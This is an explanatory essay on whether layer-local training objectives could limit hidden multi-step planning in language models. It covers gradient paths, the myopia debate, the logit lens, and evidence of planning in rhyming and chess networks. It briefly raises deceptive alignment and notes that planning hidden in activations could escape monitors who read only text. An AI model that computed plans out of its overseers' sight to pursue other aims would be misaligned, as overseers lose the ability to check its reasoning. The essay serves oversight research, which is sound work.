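# Can layer-local training objectives limit hidden multi-step planning in language models?

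## How a language model computes, and what hidden planning would be

Layer-local training is a family of methods for training neural networks in which each layer, or each small block of layers, learns from its own prediction. Ordinary training measures the error only at the network's final output and adjusts every layer to reduce it, so an early layer can learn to do work that is useful only to a much later layer. This difference may matter for AI safety because a language model computes its text using long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can read only in part. A model could therefore work several steps ahead in its activations without writing any of it down, and anyone supervising only its text would miss it. Strict layer-local training does not reward a layer for work that helps only a later block, so it might leave less room for hidden planning but make the model somewhat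 worse at predicting text.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. One run of the network from input to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass.

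Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers. The stack has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, turns the similarities into weights, and uses the weights to combine information from those earlier positions. The feedforward network then processes each position separately.

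Both parts add their results to the vector they received, so the vector becomes a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them erases it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

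Attention in these models looks only backwards. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, explains what follows from this with the sentence "Fido is a dog". Drawn as a grid for a toy model with three layers, the computation looks like this:

| | Position A | Position B | Position C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "is" | "a" | "dog" |
| Layer 3 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
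| Layer 2 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| Layer 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 |
| Token going in | "Fido" | "is" | "a" |

Each cell is the vector at one position after one layer. C2 depends on C1, directly below it, and through attention on A1 and B1. Attention lets the name "Fido" influence the prediction "dog", which the word "a" alone would hardly suggest. C2 cannot use A2, even though a model writing text one token at a time has already computed A2 by the time it reaches position C. This restriction looks wasteful, and nostalgebraist attributes it to training speed. Since each cell depends only on cells in lower rows, a computer can compute a whole row at once when the text is already complete.

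Information in the grid thus travels upwards, or upwards and to the right. A chain of dependent steps that starts at A1 might run through B2 to C3, but it can never have more links than the model has layers, however long the text. Extra positions add room for work in parallel and leave the chain no longer. To go further, the model has to write a token and take it in again at the bottom of the grid, where a reader can see it. Written reasoning, the "chain of thought" that many models produce before an answer, extends a computation in just this way. (Researchers call the longest chain that passes through no human-readable step the opaque serial depth.)

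### What next-token training rewards

A network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. During training, it predicts each next token in real text. Each prediction receives a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. In the textbook example, the loss is 0.82 nats if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 nats if it continues with "that". An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient, and training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training is end-to-end when the loss at the output is used to adjust every layer in this way.

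Each term of the loss concerns a single next token, so one might expect the resulting model to be short-sighted. The grid shows why it need not be. The prediction "dog" depends on A1 through attention, and backpropagation from the error on "dog" therefore reaches A1 and changes the weights that produced it. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the gradient that arises at position i, up to a constant factor, as a sum of two parts:

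$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the prediction at position i, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at that position. The left-hand term improves that prediction, while the sum on the right improves whatever later positions read from position i. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) say in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that this sum encourages "pre-caching", which means computing features now that only later tokens need.

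Later tokens can also shape earlier activations less directly, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Suppose a feature of the text helps predict the next token at position 50 but not at position 10. If training teaches the model to compute that feature at position 50, the shared weights then compute it at position 10 too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing and distinguish it from pre-caching. Circuit sharing complicates any attempt to make a model short-sighted by cutting gradients, because a feature useful for later predictions can appear at earlier positions even if no gradient flows back through attention.

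### Two routes for hidden planning

Hidden planning means computing several steps ahead in the activations without showing those steps in the text. It requires no intent to deceive. For example, a model is doing hidden planning if it works out an opponent's likely reply before it names a chess move, but prints only the move.

In the chess case, the planning can happen within one forward pass, up a single column of the grid. Lower layers might represent candidate moves, middle layers the replies, and upper layers the choice. The whole computation serves the next token, so a model with no incentive to prepare for later tokens could still learn to plan this way. The number of layers limits this kind of planning.

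The other route is across positions, through attention. Activations at one token can hold information that doesn't help predict the next token but is used at a later position. For instance, when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) takes this example from interpretability research on how models recall facts. Retrieving a location is far simpler than planning, but it is an example of deferred computation, which is useful only at a later layer or position. A plan carried from one token to the next without appearing in the text would need the same mechanism.

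A single computation can use both routes, passing to later positions as it moves up through the layers. Closing one route may leave the other open. For example, if training blocks all gradients between positions, the column of layers at each position can still learn to do multi-step work.

### The debate over short-sighted models

Safety researchers are interested in short-sighted, or "myopic", models because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different aim afterwards. Such a model gives up something now for a later gain, which a model that valued nothing beyond its next prediction should have no reason to do. Writers on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites, argued over whether language models are already myopic.

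In a 2023 post drafted mostly by GPT-4, the pseudonymous researcher janus distinguished several properties that the word "myopia" covered. Cognitive myopia would mean that a model computes nothing about the future. Language models lack it, since predicting a chess move well requires some thought about the reply. Value or prediction myopia would mean that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. Language models lack this too, because gradients from later predictions flow back through attention. janus expected a model to spend most of its computation preparing for later text whenever the current token is easy to predict.

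In janus's account, pretraining on human text is consequence-blind. The training text already exists, so a prediction cannot change what comes next, and training does not reward choosing tokens that would make later text easier to predict. This holds for fewer models than it did in 2023. Jurafsky and Martin now list reinforcement learning for reasoning as a standard stage after pretraining. In that stage, a model continues from its own tokens and is rewarded for a correct final answer, so training can reward a token for its effect on later ones.

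Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on janus's post, reduced the point about prediction to a toy model with a shared component f and two predictors. The first predictor uses f's output to predict z₁. The second uses f's output and the true value of z₁ to predict z₂. Training adjusts f to reduce both errors but adjusts each predictor only to reduce its own. The predictor of z₁ is therefore short-sighted, but if f is too small to serve both predictors perfectly, training will trade some accuracy on z₁ for accuracy on z₂. David Krueger asked whether this would happen with unlimited capacity. Oesterheld thought it would not, because the trade-off comes from the two tasks competing for limited capacity.

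There is some evidence of that competition in language models. Monea and colleagues gave each token a companion slot, so that one vector carries information forward for later positions and the other makes the prediction and drops out of memory after 64 tokens. The separated models had a lower loss than standard ones, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters, the smallest size tested, and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion, the largest. Part of that gain came from extra computation. A control model that had the extra step but kept both jobs in one vector still had a loss about 0.02 nats higher than the separated design at every size, and this gap is the better estimate of how much the competition raises the loss. Most of these runs used a single random seed, and a lower loss does not show what the forward-looking vectors contain.

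Some people were not alarmed by the lack of myopia. In *simulator framing and confusions about llms*, Beth Barnes wrote that she had mistakenly believed for a while that GPT-style models are purely myopic, though she wasn't sure anyone else had made this mistake. She guessed that preparation for later tokens has little effect on the words a model outputs. A commenter called porby went further, arguing that if two continuations are equally likely, raising the probability of the one that makes later text easier to predict would worsen the current loss and bring no benefit, since in pretraining the next token comes from a fixed text. Another commenter replied that how a model allocates its computation is a separate matter. Some attention heads do little except record, at each position, what the previous token was. That record is of little use at that position and mostly serves "induction heads",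 which look back from later positions to continue a repeated pattern. porby accepted the correction, which matters for oversight because someone who reads only the output would see well-calibrated words but no trace of the computation that prepares for later ones.

If gradients through attention give a model its incentive to prepare for later tokens, training can block those gradients. In a post, janus described adding "stop-gradients" to the attention layers, which leave the forward pass unchanged but prevent errors at later tokens from adjusting earlier activations. At Conjecture, an AI safety company, janus and colleagues had trained four ordinary transformers and four myopic ones, which used stop-gradients, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The myopic models performed worse, by a minimal amount at the smallest size and by more at larger sizes. janus gave no figures and cautioned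 against treating the runs as strong evidence, but Wu and colleagues published measurements of the same kind of intervention the following year. A reader of the post suggested that the constraint might make models easier to interpret, because transformers prepare for later tokens so indirectly, but nobody in the thread tested this. janus also cautioned that a myopic training goal does not guarantee a myopic model, because a network can learn something other than what its training was meant to teach.

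### Reading a layer before the last one

Blocking gradients between positions does not affect the route across layers. The obvious thing to inspect along that route is the residual stream. In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced a simple way to do this in *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. GPT-2's last step converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each of its 50,257 tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there.

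In GPT-2 the results often made sense. The lowest layers gave nonsense or crude guesses of the right part of speech. Later layers gave better guesses, and the probabilities were frequently close to the final ones long before the last of the 48 layers. After "model with 175", the guess at the intermediate layers was "million", but the final prediction was a comma (the text actually continued with "billion"). This progression is a by-product of how GPT-2 happened to train. As nostalgebraist noted, a network could perform the same computation but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then show only gibberish.

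The lens also misses some information in GPT-2 itself. Given a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The lower layers must have held enough information to recover the word, but in a form that does not look like a next-token prediction.

A layer-local objective would make the readable progression a requirement by training each layer or block to produce a sensible prediction of the next token. Whether that would also limit hidden multi-step planning is an open question. Answering it requires weighing the performance lost, measured in nats of prediction loss or in accuracy on tasks that need several steps, against how much more of the model's computation a monitor could catch. The "plasma" example suggests that a vector that yields a clean prediction can also carry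 a good deal of other information, which may limit the gain in oversight.

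## Which training signals a layer-local objective removes

A layer learns to do work for a later layer only if the later layer's errors adjust the earlier layer's weights during training. Judging a layer-local objective therefore requires listing which errors still reach which layers. The formulas and path counts below follow from the chain rule and the transformer architecture. They describe training incentives and do not measure what a trained network does.

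To predict the next token partway up the stack, a layer needs an auxiliary head, a small network that turns the layer's vectors into scores for every token. Developers usually discard the heads after training. Let ℓ⁽ᵐ⁾ be the loss on the prediction from layer m, added up over all positions, and let θ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the weights of layer k. End-to-end training of a model with L layers has a single loss at the top, so layer k receives the gradient

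$$\nabla_{\theta^{(k)}}\,\ell^{(L)}$$

This expression does not depend on how well layer k could predict by itself. *COST-EFF* (2022), a method for training language models that can stop at an early layer, is motivated by the problem that shallow layers trained with only a final loss cannot make confident predictions and instead serve the deep ones.

### Adding losses without cutting gradients

Deep supervision gives intermediate layers prediction losses of their own while gradients keep flowing through the whole network. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write the objective as the final loss plus a weighted sum of the intermediate losses. (The image classifier Inception gave its intermediate losses a weight of 0.3.) Layer k influences its own prediction and all the predictions above it, but none below. Its gradient is therefore

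$$\sum_{m=k}^{L}\lambda_m\,\nabla_{\theta^{(k)}}\,\ell^{(m)}$$

where λₘ is the weight on layer m's loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks*, give a sum of this form for image classifiers with several exits, which are heads that let a model answer early and save computation.

The term for the top layer, m = L, is the end-to-end gradient multiplied by a constant, so deep supervision keeps the whole reward for deferred computation. It also adds similar rewards, since a loss at layer 5 rewards layer 2 for preparing something that layer 5 can use. The term for m = k rewards layer k for predicting well immediately, which can conflict with the other terms. Li and colleagues describe this as a conflict between features that suit the current exit and information that later exits need.

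The weights determine the outcome of this conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature raises layer k's own loss by 0.01 nats because it takes up room there, but lowers the final loss by 0.03 nats. End-to-end training keeps the feature. If the layers in between are unaffected, deep supervision also keeps it when the weights are equal, and drops it only when layer k's loss has more than three times the weight of the final loss.

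In image networks, local losses can strongly influence training. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) measured how closely each exit's gradient aligned with the total gradient. When they trained a network and all its exits together from the start, the middle exits dominated. When they first trained the network on its final loss alone and then continued with all the exits, the deepest exits dominated. With the full computing budget, a small vision transformer reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet under joint training and 78.3% under the two-stage schedule.

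Language models show a similar tension. *LayerSkip* (2024) reports that applying a loss at every layer on every training step reduced the last layer's accuracy. The tension looks milder when these losses have moderate weights. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, describes an experiment with one loss halfway through the computation and another at the end. Giving the halfway loss more weight improved the halfway prediction and largely preserved the final one.

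Two common adjustments do not change the incentives. Early layers have more terms in their sums than late ones, so *COST-EFF* and Li and colleagues divide layer k's sum by L − k + 1, which changes the size of the update but removes no term. Developers can also freeze a finished network and then train the heads. This sends no gradient into the network, so the heads only read what end-to-end training has already produced, much as the logit lens does.

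### Cutting the gradient between blocks

Gradient isolation divides the network into blocks of one or more layers and puts a stop-gradient at each boundary, so that no block's errors reach the blocks before it. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, train each block in this way from its own loss alone. If every block is a single layer, one term of the sum survives:

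$$\nabla_{\theta^{(k)}}\,\ell^{(k)}$$

In the invented example, training now removes the feature from layer k, because the layer's objective no longer includes the 0.03-nat reduction in loss at the top of the network. If the feature had no effect on the layer's own loss, training on that loss would neither encourage nor discourage it.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, break the two gradients into factors that show what isolation replaces. The gradient that arrives at the vector leaving block k is

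$$\underbrace{M_k^{\top}W^{\top}\delta}_{\text{end-to-end}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{J_k^{\top}W_k^{\top}\delta_k}_{\text{isolated}}$$

In end-to-end training, δ is the error in the final scores and W is the matrix that produces those scores. Mₖ describes how the network's last vector responds to a small change in block k's output. It includes everything later blocks do with that output, so any training signal for helping them has to pass through Mₖ. Training blocks in isolation replaces Mₖ with Jₖ, which describes only how block k's own head responds. The block learns to produce output that its own head can use, even if a different output would be more useful to a later block.

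The two gradients still point in partly similar directions. In a 40-million-parameter model with four isolated blocks, Yin and colleagues found a cosine of 0.52 between them when each head learned its own score matrix (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) also found that local updates still pointed downhill on the true loss, though the agreement shrank with distance from the output. Much of what later layers need also seems to be useful for predicting the next token right away.

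SOLO itself raised the cosine to 0.70 through a partial leak in the isolation. All its heads share a read-only copy of the final matrix W from the previous training step. Only the final loss updates W, and no block receives the derivative of a deeper block's loss. But the copy still carries information back to earlier blocks, because W reflects what the final block has learned from earlier batches. According to the formula, this does not restore the reward for deferred computation, since Jₖ still takes the place of Mₖ. The shared copy does give the blocks a common format. When Yin and colleagues rotated the shared matrix differently for each block, later blocks had to translate what they received, and the model's predictions got worse. A shared matrix might therefore make it easier for isolated blocks to build on one another, even though no loss rewards this.

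### Paths through a three-by-three grid

In the "Fido is a dog" grid, A1 (the vector at "Fido" after layer 1) can reach a loss by six paths under end-to-end training. One leads to A3 through A2, two lead to B3 through A2 or B2, and three lead to C3 through A2, B2 or C2. Errors travel back along the same paths unless a stop-gradient blocks them.

The table lists the losses that can adjust A1 under each objective. "Loss at B2", for example, means the error of a head's prediction from layer 2 at position B. Each head reads a single position except where noted.

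| Training objective | Losses that adjust A1 | Paths | Reward for helping later layers | Reward for helping later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | A3, B3, C3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Deep supervision | A1, A2, B2, C2, A3, B3, C3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Single layers isolated | A1 | 1 | No | Only through key and value weights |
| Single layers isolated, heads with attention | A1, B1, C1 | 3 | No, but the head acts as an extra layer | Yes |
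| Layers 1–2 as one block, layer 3 as another | A2, B2, C2 | 3 | Within the block | Yes |
| Positions isolated, layers connected | A3 | 1 | Yes | Only through key and value weights |

Isolating single layers also removes nearly all the reward for pre-caching, even though the method separates layers, not positions. At position B, attention in layer 1 reads the token vectors that enter the layer, not A1, which is the layer's output at position A. Attention in layer 2 does read A1, but a stop-gradient between the layers prevents layer 2's loss from adjusting it. Only the loss at position A can still adjust A1.

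The exception comes from how attention reads earlier positions. It multiplies each earlier vector by two matrices to produce a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the content passed on. The loss on the later prediction trains both matrices. When Wu and colleagues blocked gradients between positions, they applied the key and value weights to a detached copy of the earlier vectors and explicitly counted those weights as part of the later forward pass. A layer can therefore still learn what information to take from earlier positions. But keys and values are linear functions of existing vectors (apart from a normalisation step), so this learning cannot produce an elaborate new feature at the earlier position. The vectors for the input tokens are another small exception. In Moon and colleagues' set-up, the first block's loss trains them, and attention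 lets errors at later positions contribute to that training.

An artificial task from Wu and colleagues shows why a path such as A1 to B2 matters. The correct output at each position is either the current input or the sum of the sines of ten scaled earlier inputs. In an efficient two-layer solution, layer 1 computes the sine of each input as it arrives, and layer 2 adds up the earlier sines. Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned to compute the sines in advance. Since the current sine doesn't affect the current output, only an error at a later position can train layer 1 to compute it. Training each layer in strict isolation would remove that training signal, and putting both layers in one block would restore it.

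An auxiliary head with attention also restores the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions. If layer 1's head at position C can attend to A1, the error on that prediction adjusts A1 directly. Moon and colleagues compared a head that processes one position at a time with one that contains a full transformer block, and Yin and colleagues normally used two transformer blocks in each head. Heads with attention reward even the last layer of an isolated block for preparing for later tokens. A head with several processing steps can also reward a layer for an intermediate result that becomes useful only after more processing. The loss itself can reward looking ahead at a single position. In one variant, Moon and colleagues trained the first block to predict the token after next as well as the next one.

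Most isolated language models are far from the strict case. Moon and colleagues used blocks of three to twelve layers, and Yin and colleagues' main models had blocks of six or twelve. Training within each block is end-to-end, so all the usual incentives apply there. Laskin and colleagues' "greedy" method, which they tried on a small four-layer transformer, comes closest to the strict case. They also tested overlapping blocks, where neighbouring blocks share a layer. If the blocks were layers 1–2 and 2–3, training would push layer 1 to compute features useful to layer 2, and layer 2 to compute features useful to layer 3, but it would not push layer 1 to compute a feature that only layer 3 could use.

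The last row of the table is the stop-gradient method, which janus used and which Wu and colleagues used to estimate how much higher a model's loss is without an incentive to pre-cache. The method keeps the path from A1 through A2 to A3, so the model still has an incentive to plan a chess move within a single position.

### A two-hop example

Strict isolation still allows some computations that need two layers to cooperate. For example, to continue the text "*Jane Eyre*'s author's mother was called" with "Maria" without writing any reasoning, a model needs two hops, one from the book to Charlotte Brontë and another from her to her mother, Maria Branwell. A lower layer could retrieve Brontë at the word "author". An upper layer could then read Brontë's name from that position through attention and retrieve the mother at the word "called".

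End-to-end training rewards the first hop directly, because the error on "Maria" flows back to the lower layer. When each layer is trained in isolation with a simple head, that error cannot reach the lower layer. The lower layer's own target at "author" is the possessive ending "'s", and Brontë's name does not help predict it. So this sentence does not train the lower layer to make the first hop.

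Other sentences train the lower layer to retrieve Brontë. In "*Jane Eyre*'s author Charlotte Brontë", her name comes right after "author", so the lower layer's own loss rewards retrieving it. The question about her mother has the same words up to "author", and since attention looks only backwards, the model's activations at that word are identical in both texts. The lower layer therefore retrieves Brontë in the question too. The upper layer receives this representation as input, and its own loss on "Maria" rewards using it. The model can then make both hops, although no loss ever rewarded the lower layer for helping the upper one.

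The argument is weaker for the word order "the mother of the author of *Jane Eyre*". The preceding words differ from those in a plain statement about the author, so the first hop, identifying the author, has to generalize from one phrasing to another. The shared weights that Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing make that generalization plausible but do not guarantee it.

Experiments on ordinary models suggest that the second hop is harder to learn. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer end-to-end on artificial facts, each linking one entity to another, and on some two-hop combinations of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, even if the first fact had appeared only by itself. When the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy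 stayed near chance.

The cause was in the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. Training on single facts therefore did not require the upper layers to learn how to look up a fact from an intermediate result. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found a related split between layers in large language models of the time, in which middle-to-upper layers at the last position resolved the second hop.

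Zhang and colleagues' model failed even though gradients flowed freely through it, and the layers nearest the output lacked the necessary skill. Isolation would not block the training signal for the second hop, because an upper layer would still be rewarded for a correct two-hop answer. But it could make the problem worse, because each isolated layer would be rewarded for finishing single facts as early as it can, leaving the upper layers even less practice at looking things up. In Moon and colleagues' isolated models, blocks after the first barely improved on the predictions they inherited, a pattern the researchers call representation myopia. None of these experiments tested two-hop questions on an isolated model.

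### Incentive and capacity

A layer has an incentive to do some work if doing it lowers a loss that adjusts the layer's weights. A network has the capacity for that work if its trained weights can carry it out. In the two-hop example, each layer does exactly what its own loss rewards, and the layers still compute two steps together without writing down the first. This can happen even without the failure janus warned about, in which training may not instil its goal.

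End-to-end training can also reward useful cooperation between layers without producing a model capable of hidden multi-step reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained this way on a two-step question, which required going from a named person to someone born in the same year, and then from that second person to the year. The prompt asked for the year directly and left no room for written reasoning. Most models scored close to chance. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, began to do better than guessing, and this advantage mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question. Larger models may well do better, so a low score at this scale is weak evidence about the limits of hidden reasoning.

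Zhang and colleagues gained capacity by changing their model's architecture so that the top four layers shared weights with the bottom four. This let the circuits that looked up the first fact also look up the second. The modified model answered two-hop questions correctly in all test conditions, including those where the standard model had stayed near chance.

Greater width can also help networks trained without gradients from later layers. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained image networks one layer at a time and froze each layer before adding the next, so no layer received a gradient from a later one. Narrow networks did worse than end-to-end versions. At 32 times the base width, a four-layer network did slightly better than its end-to-end version, with a peak accuracy of 78.3% against 77.4%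 in one pair of runs. The loss compared altered copies of an image rather than predicting next tokens, so the result applies only loosely to language models. Still, it shows that useful features can form and survive without a gradient from later layers.

*Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021), however, argues that a greedy local loss leads a block to discard information that later blocks need. A transformer's residual stream partly protects against this because it keeps earlier content by default. Moon and colleagues note that their results do not directly show whether isolated blocks discarded anything.

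Strict isolation should matter most for intermediate results that are never useful as predictions themselves. Charlotte Brontë's name is often the next token, so a layer's own loss can train it to retrieve the name. In Wu and colleagues' task, the sine of the current input never helps with the current output, so a strictly isolated first layer would never be trained to compute it. Chess replies are an intermediate case. Game records train a layer to predict the reply to a move that appears in the text, but they don't directly train it to work out replies to moves that nobody has played.

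## Evidence that language models plan internally

A layer-local objective can only limit hidden planning that ordinary training would otherwise produce, so its usefulness for this purpose depends on how much planning ordinary models do. Some researchers look for planning by reading a model's activations to find out what they encode. Others change the activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the model were following a plan. The second test is stronger because it shows whether the model uses what it encodes.

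### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

The best-known case is a rhyming couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

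To trace the computation, the researchers built a more readable substitute for the model's feedforward networks out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to the features that contributed to it. An important group was active on the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line.

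The substitute only approximates the real model, so the researchers tested this account by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" and changed the words in the middle to fit. When they suppressed both words and strengthened a "green" feature from another poem, the model became much more likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

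This planning uses both routes, since successive layers at the newline turn a sound into candidate words, and attention then carries those candidates to later positions. Most of the benefit comes several tokens later, so ordinary training can reward the planning through the errors on those later tokens. The planned rhyme could also help determine how the line begins, so a loss on the next token alone might still reward a weak version of the plan.

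In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues traced a case that depends more on layers. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for "capital" to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became Sacramento. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

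These examples are selected successes. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. A missing feature could mean that the model was not planning or that the substitute missed the plan.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because its weights are not public. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. For example, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then scaled this difference up slightly and added it to the activations at one token of a new poem.

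After steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

What steering shows about planning depends on where in the text it works. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters respond to steering at the last word of the first line, not at the newline. Changing the activations at that word might only change the sound that the model looks up when it needs a rhyme, without affecting any plan.

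A second test by Maar and colleagues addresses this objection. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to supply the final word again. All the models produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line already made that rhyme more likely. The topic of the first line could explain part of this effect, because related lines tend to use related words.

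*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) did not reproduce the Claude result in small open models, using the same kind of readable substitute as Lindsey and colleagues. Across 8,640 generated lines, changes at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. An injected signal almost always influenced the next token but had faded completely six words later, whereas a plan would have to last until the end of the line. The models seemed to choose the rhyme only when they reached it. The paper calls the planning result "not recovered" rather than refuted, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is an estimated hundreds of times larger than the models tested.

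Planning ability seems to depend on model size. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave five Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded. As size increased, the ability to represent a coming word grew faster than the ability to choose suitable words leading up to it.

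In the "accountant" example, the model doesn't need to compute anything at one position for use at a later one. To predict "an", the layers at the current position have to work out "accountant" first, and the error on "an" trains them to do so. Blocking gradients between positions would preserve this training signal. Isolating the layers would stop it from reaching a lower layer from the layers above, although the lower layer could still learn from other sentences to retrieve "accountant", as with Charlotte Brontë's name.

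### Look-ahead in a chess network

The strongest early evidence of planning inside a transformer came from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine also searches through possible continuations, but the researchers switched this search off, so the network had to choose a move in a single forward pass through its 15 layers.

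Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a position, much as a language model treats each token. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move while choosing the first.

To test this, they used activation patching. They altered each board slightly so that the best move changed, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Patching the destination square of the third move had a large effect. At layer 10, it was enough on average to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to about 13%. Patching most other squares had a much smaller effect.

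An attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting just one of this head's attention weights to zero often did more damage than removing the other 4,095 together. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a classifier trained in the same way on a network with random weights.

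This look-ahead happens across the network's layers, with attention passing information between squares. It does not happen from one token to the next, as in a poem, because the network sees the whole board at once and produces one move. Leela's training also favours looking ahead, because the network learns to predict the choices of a search that has already examined future moves. Training on ordinary text rarely rewards foresight so consistently.

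Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found effects from the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares involved in one winning line, the network often switched to another.

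A network's internal plan does not always determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela and found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its late layers had shifted the choice towards safer-looking moves. When the researchers steered it away from that preference, it recovered the correct answer in 71.7% of the puzzles. A monitor that reads intermediate predictions could therefore detect a solution that never appears in the output, but it could also report a discarded solution as the network's decision.

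### What a probe can prove

The classifier in the chess study is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from another model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about its target, but not that the network uses that information. Cruz's probes, for instance, could partly predict the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves gave no clear evidence that they affected the network's choice.

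The rhyming experiments show a similar gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes could decode the coming rhyme from the activations of many models, but patching at the line boundary showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information there. In the other models, the information might be a by-product of reading the first line. Counting successful probes would overstate how many models plan.

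A probe can also succeed by using a shortcut. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the length of a model's written reasoning before the model wrote it. The probes predicted this length well on two tasks in which the model works through a list one item at a time. On those tasks, the length of the reasoning depends mainly on the length of the list, which is given in the prompt. The same kind of probe did poorly on a task without this shortcut.

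A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes, which read one token at a time, barely beat chance at predicting reasoning models' final answers. Probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded on the same models.

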